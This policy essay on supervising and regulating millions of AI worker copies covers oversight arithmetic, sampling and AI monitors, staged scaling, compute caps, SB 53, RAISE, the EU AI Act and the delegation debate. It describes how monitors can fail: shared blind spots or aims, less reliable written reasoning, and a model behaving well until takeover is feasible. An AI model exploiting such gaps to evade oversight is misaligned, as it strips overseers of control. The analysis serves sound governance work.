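The idea has nevertheless reached Washington's policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank CNAS by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers what a state that had fallen behind might do. Stokes writes that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). He also wants the government to plan for bombing data centers. But he calls that the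 most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. It attributes the danger largely to the expectation that whoever builds AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as nuclear powers did with their weapons during the Cold War, so that a rival would gain little by attacking first. The choice between the two plans depends on whether a lead could become permanent. If it could, resilient data centers would protect a state that was about to dominate everyone else, but if it couldn't, vulnerable ones would only tempt a nervous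 government to strike.

Racing to get ahead may not make a country safer. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarizes a game-theoretic paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who conclude that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy at home. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of both countries to want an agreement for these reasons. Each would still fear that the other was hiding a data center full of self-improving AI.

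## How such a workforce could be supervised and limited

Even if rival governments signed an agreement, someone would have to check what the AI systems were doing. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was 7 million worker-equivalents. If a company employed 10,000 people to oversee that many, each person would have 700 AI workers to watch and about 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

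On Epoch's figures, each worker-equivalent goes through about 2.7 million tokens a day, or two million words. An overseer who has 41 seconds to check that text and reads 240 words a minute would see about 164 words, or one in 12,000. Reading all of it would take one person almost 18 working days.

The company could have people check only a small random sample of the work. This takes little staff time and is good at finding common faults. If agents cheat on 0.8% of ten million tasks and people examine one task in 1,000, they will see about 80 cases. But a single act that does irreversible damage has only a 0.1% chance of being in the sample, and even then people would probably examine it too late to prevent the damage.

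The company could instead run fewer systems. If every AI worker got an hour of human attention a day, 10,000 overseers could supervise 80,000 of them, about 1% of the 7 million. The company would give up the other 99% of the output, and a less careful competitor would probably take its customers.

The remaining option is to have AI check AI, which takes extra compute and still produces work for people. If each AI worker takes 1,000 actions a day and the monitor flags one harmless action in 1,000, it raises 7 million false alarms a day, and the overseers again have 41 seconds to review each one. With one false alarm per 100,000 actions, they have over an hour for each, but a monitor that flags less usually also misses more misconduct. A monitor that runs on the same model as the workers may also share their blind spots, or even their aims.

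### Training and inspecting the models

A developer could supervise its models less if it could rely on their character. If later training mostly selects among characters a model has already learned, as Amodei thinks, a developer could select a good one. This would address the cause of misalignment in every copy at once. It might also make coups harder, because a model with firm values could refuse an illegal order. But a model that refuses orders on principle is harder to correct if its principles are wrong.

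It is also hard to confirm that the training worked, since a flaw might not show up in testing or small-scale use, as Amodei warns.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. This could reveal a hidden aim or loyalty that tests of behavior would miss, and one inspection would cover every copy with the same weights. The UK's AI Security Institute says that such methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

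### Watching agents at work

Monitoring is meant to catch mistakes and unauthorized actions or plans. AI models now commonly review other models' actions, written reasoning or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of these techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

On December 2, 2026, the institute reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The evidence comes from the institute's own tests of models before release. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the same trend and considers models' written reasoning less and less reliable as evidence of what they intend.

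This is worrying because it comes from both a government body that doesn't sell models and a developer with reasons to play it down. A company that plans to replace human attention with AI monitors can't assume they will work as well on its next model, though this doesn't mean that monitors have stopped working.

Monitoring also does little about a coup, since whoever runs the monitor can tell it what to ignore.

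### Growing in stages

A developer could start with a small number of copies and add more only if nothing goes wrong. This protects against mistakes that are too rare to show up in a short test. If 1,000 instances run for 30 days without a serious incident, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 per instance per day. But at that rate, ten million instances could still cause 1,000 incidents a day.

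Expanding in smaller steps is safer. After a month without incidents at one size, the developer can expect at most about one incident a day at ten times that size, and people could investigate those before expanding again. Growing from 1,000 systems to ten million in tenfold steps takes at least four months without incidents, which is a long time in a close race.

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent and that somebody notices them. Expanding in stages would give little warning if a model behaved well until there were enough copies for a takeover to succeed.

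### Limiting compute and AI research

A cap on compute would directly limit the number of copies, and it would be easier to check than most rules because large data centers are hard to hide. The cap would have to tighten over time, because the same chips can run more copies of equal ability as models become more efficient. It also would not restrict what the permitted copies are used for.

Limits on AI research by AI target the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Kahn. It is hard to say where such a limit should begin, because OpenAI's researchers already hand so much of their work to agents. An inspector would also struggle to tell research on better software from any other computing.

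### Sharing access and information

Exclusive access to the best AI could make a coup easier. If courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival companies could all use systems as good as the government's, they would be more likely to spot a plot and resist it. However, wider access also makes it easier for a terrorist to get expert help from an AI. It also leaves people unequal, because somebody with 100,000 chips can run 100 times as many copies of a model as somebody with 1,000.

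Public disclosure helps outsiders anticipate these dangers, but doesn't prevent them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure is less useful the more companies leave out, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

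### Laws in force and on the way

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* became law in September 2025 and covers models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A developer of such a model must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if its revenue is above $500 million a year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

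Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as one if it injures or kills someone. If nobody is hurt, it generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it offers little protection against a president who concentrates power by legal means.

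New York's RAISE Act is very similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the governor and legislative leaders will get a yearly summary with anonymized totals. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue.

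Regulators also have limited attention. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September. The governor also suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving the government ways to check their claims. They see this approach as a first step and want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

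The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks including loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

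These powers are useful only if officials know what to investigate. The Chinese business outlet Yicai quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

### A proposed ban and two appeals

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition would clearly cover what Amodei calls "powerful AI." Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

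The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies support it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including those from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reason magazine reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

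International efforts are much weaker. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a one-year target for developing a global framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

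### Do the rules cover numbers or internal use?

None of these rules limits how many copies a developer can run.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Limits the number of copies? | Covers use inside the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Partly, through risk plans and confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Partly, much as in California |
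| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | No, but more inference compute can trigger a new assessment | Probably, but the law is unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed | Not directly | Yes, at every stage of development |

The American state laws count the compute that trains a model, including later fine-tuning, but not the compute that runs it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about $10^{25}$ operations a day for inference in October 2025, enough to equal the legal threshold for training every ten days. A developer could go from a thousand copies of a model to ten million without crossing any new threshold.

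The EU comes closest to regulating how many copies of a model run at once. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the EU's code of practice treats an increase in inference compute as a possible reason to reassess a model. But this seems to be because a model becomes more capable when it has more compute to think with, so running ten times as many copies of an unchanged model probably would not count.

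The proposed American ban targets capability too. A company would violate it with a single superintelligent copy, but might not with a billion copies that each fall slightly short of superintelligence. That could depend on whether a court treated those copies as one system able to disempower humanity.

Companies use their best models internally first, often with fewer safeguards and more access to important systems than customers get. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". Developers must publish transparency reports only when they make a model available to others. For internal use, regulators get confidential summaries without the underlying data, usually every three months, and a model could change a great deal between summaries.

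*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says it "remains an open question" whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because a company that builds a model into its own tools has put that model into service. Even so, the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market, which is a serious gap. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face hack.

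UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute wants to help set technical standards but isn't trying to impose requirements. Pachocki would go further and make the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, and have outside auditors and governments enforce them.

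One modest improvement would be to require developers to report how much work their AI systems do internally, and what kind. OpenAI already measures this and has published some of the figures voluntarily. These figures would not show whether the systems were safe, but a regulator would at least know when an AI workforce had grown tenfold.

### Should people ever hand over decisions?

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly debated whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the power to make decisions. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge but did not name Anthropic.

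Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favors surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The argument for letting AI systems make some decisions is that human control can make those decisions worse. If an AI diagnosed illnesses much more accurately than any doctor, and doctors could overrule it, some patients would die because doctors overruled it wrongly. Human control may also be only formal. An overseer who spends 41 seconds approving the work of each of 700 AI workers has the authority to reject it but makes few real decisions.

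The case against letting AIs decide is that many decisions require more than skill. How to divide a health budget between children and the elderly, for example, depends on what people value, and an AI's values could be subtly wrong without anyone noticing for years. By then, people might no longer have the knowledge or the power to take the decision back. People may also reasonably want to govern themselves even if AIs could do it better.

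Amodei's distinction is useful, but many small tasks can add up to governing. Deciding every application for disability benefits in effect sets a country's welfare policy, even though each decision is a single task. It therefore seems safer to hand over decisions only where people can still check the overall pattern and reverse it.

### The case against slowing down

The most obvious drawback of slowing down is that cures and other benefits arrive later. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay caused ten million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 800. To do that, a year of safety work would have to remove about 4% of the risk if the risk is 3%, the median AI expert's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, or almost a third of it if the risk is 0.4%, the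 superforecasters' estimate.

This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that people use the year well, which is far from certain.

Rules can also do harm. Amodei warns that they may destroy economic value, coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right, or worsen the problem they are meant to solve. In January 2026 he favored limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. That was before the hack of Hugging Face and before he called on developers to slow down.

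Rivals are a harder problem, because if the signers of the Paris Call slowed down alone, Google, Meta and Chinese developers could overtake them, and the most powerful AI might end up with whoever was least careful. A country in the lead can give up some of that lead to work on safety, but not indefinitely. The risk of being overtaken is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds everyone and that each side can verify.

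Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need to build defenses. Kahn finds this circular, because the defense against powerful AI would be more powerful AI. The argument is only partly circular, since defenders do need models at least as good as the attackers'. But they could put more of their existing compute into defense without training a stronger model first. Pachocki himself writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".
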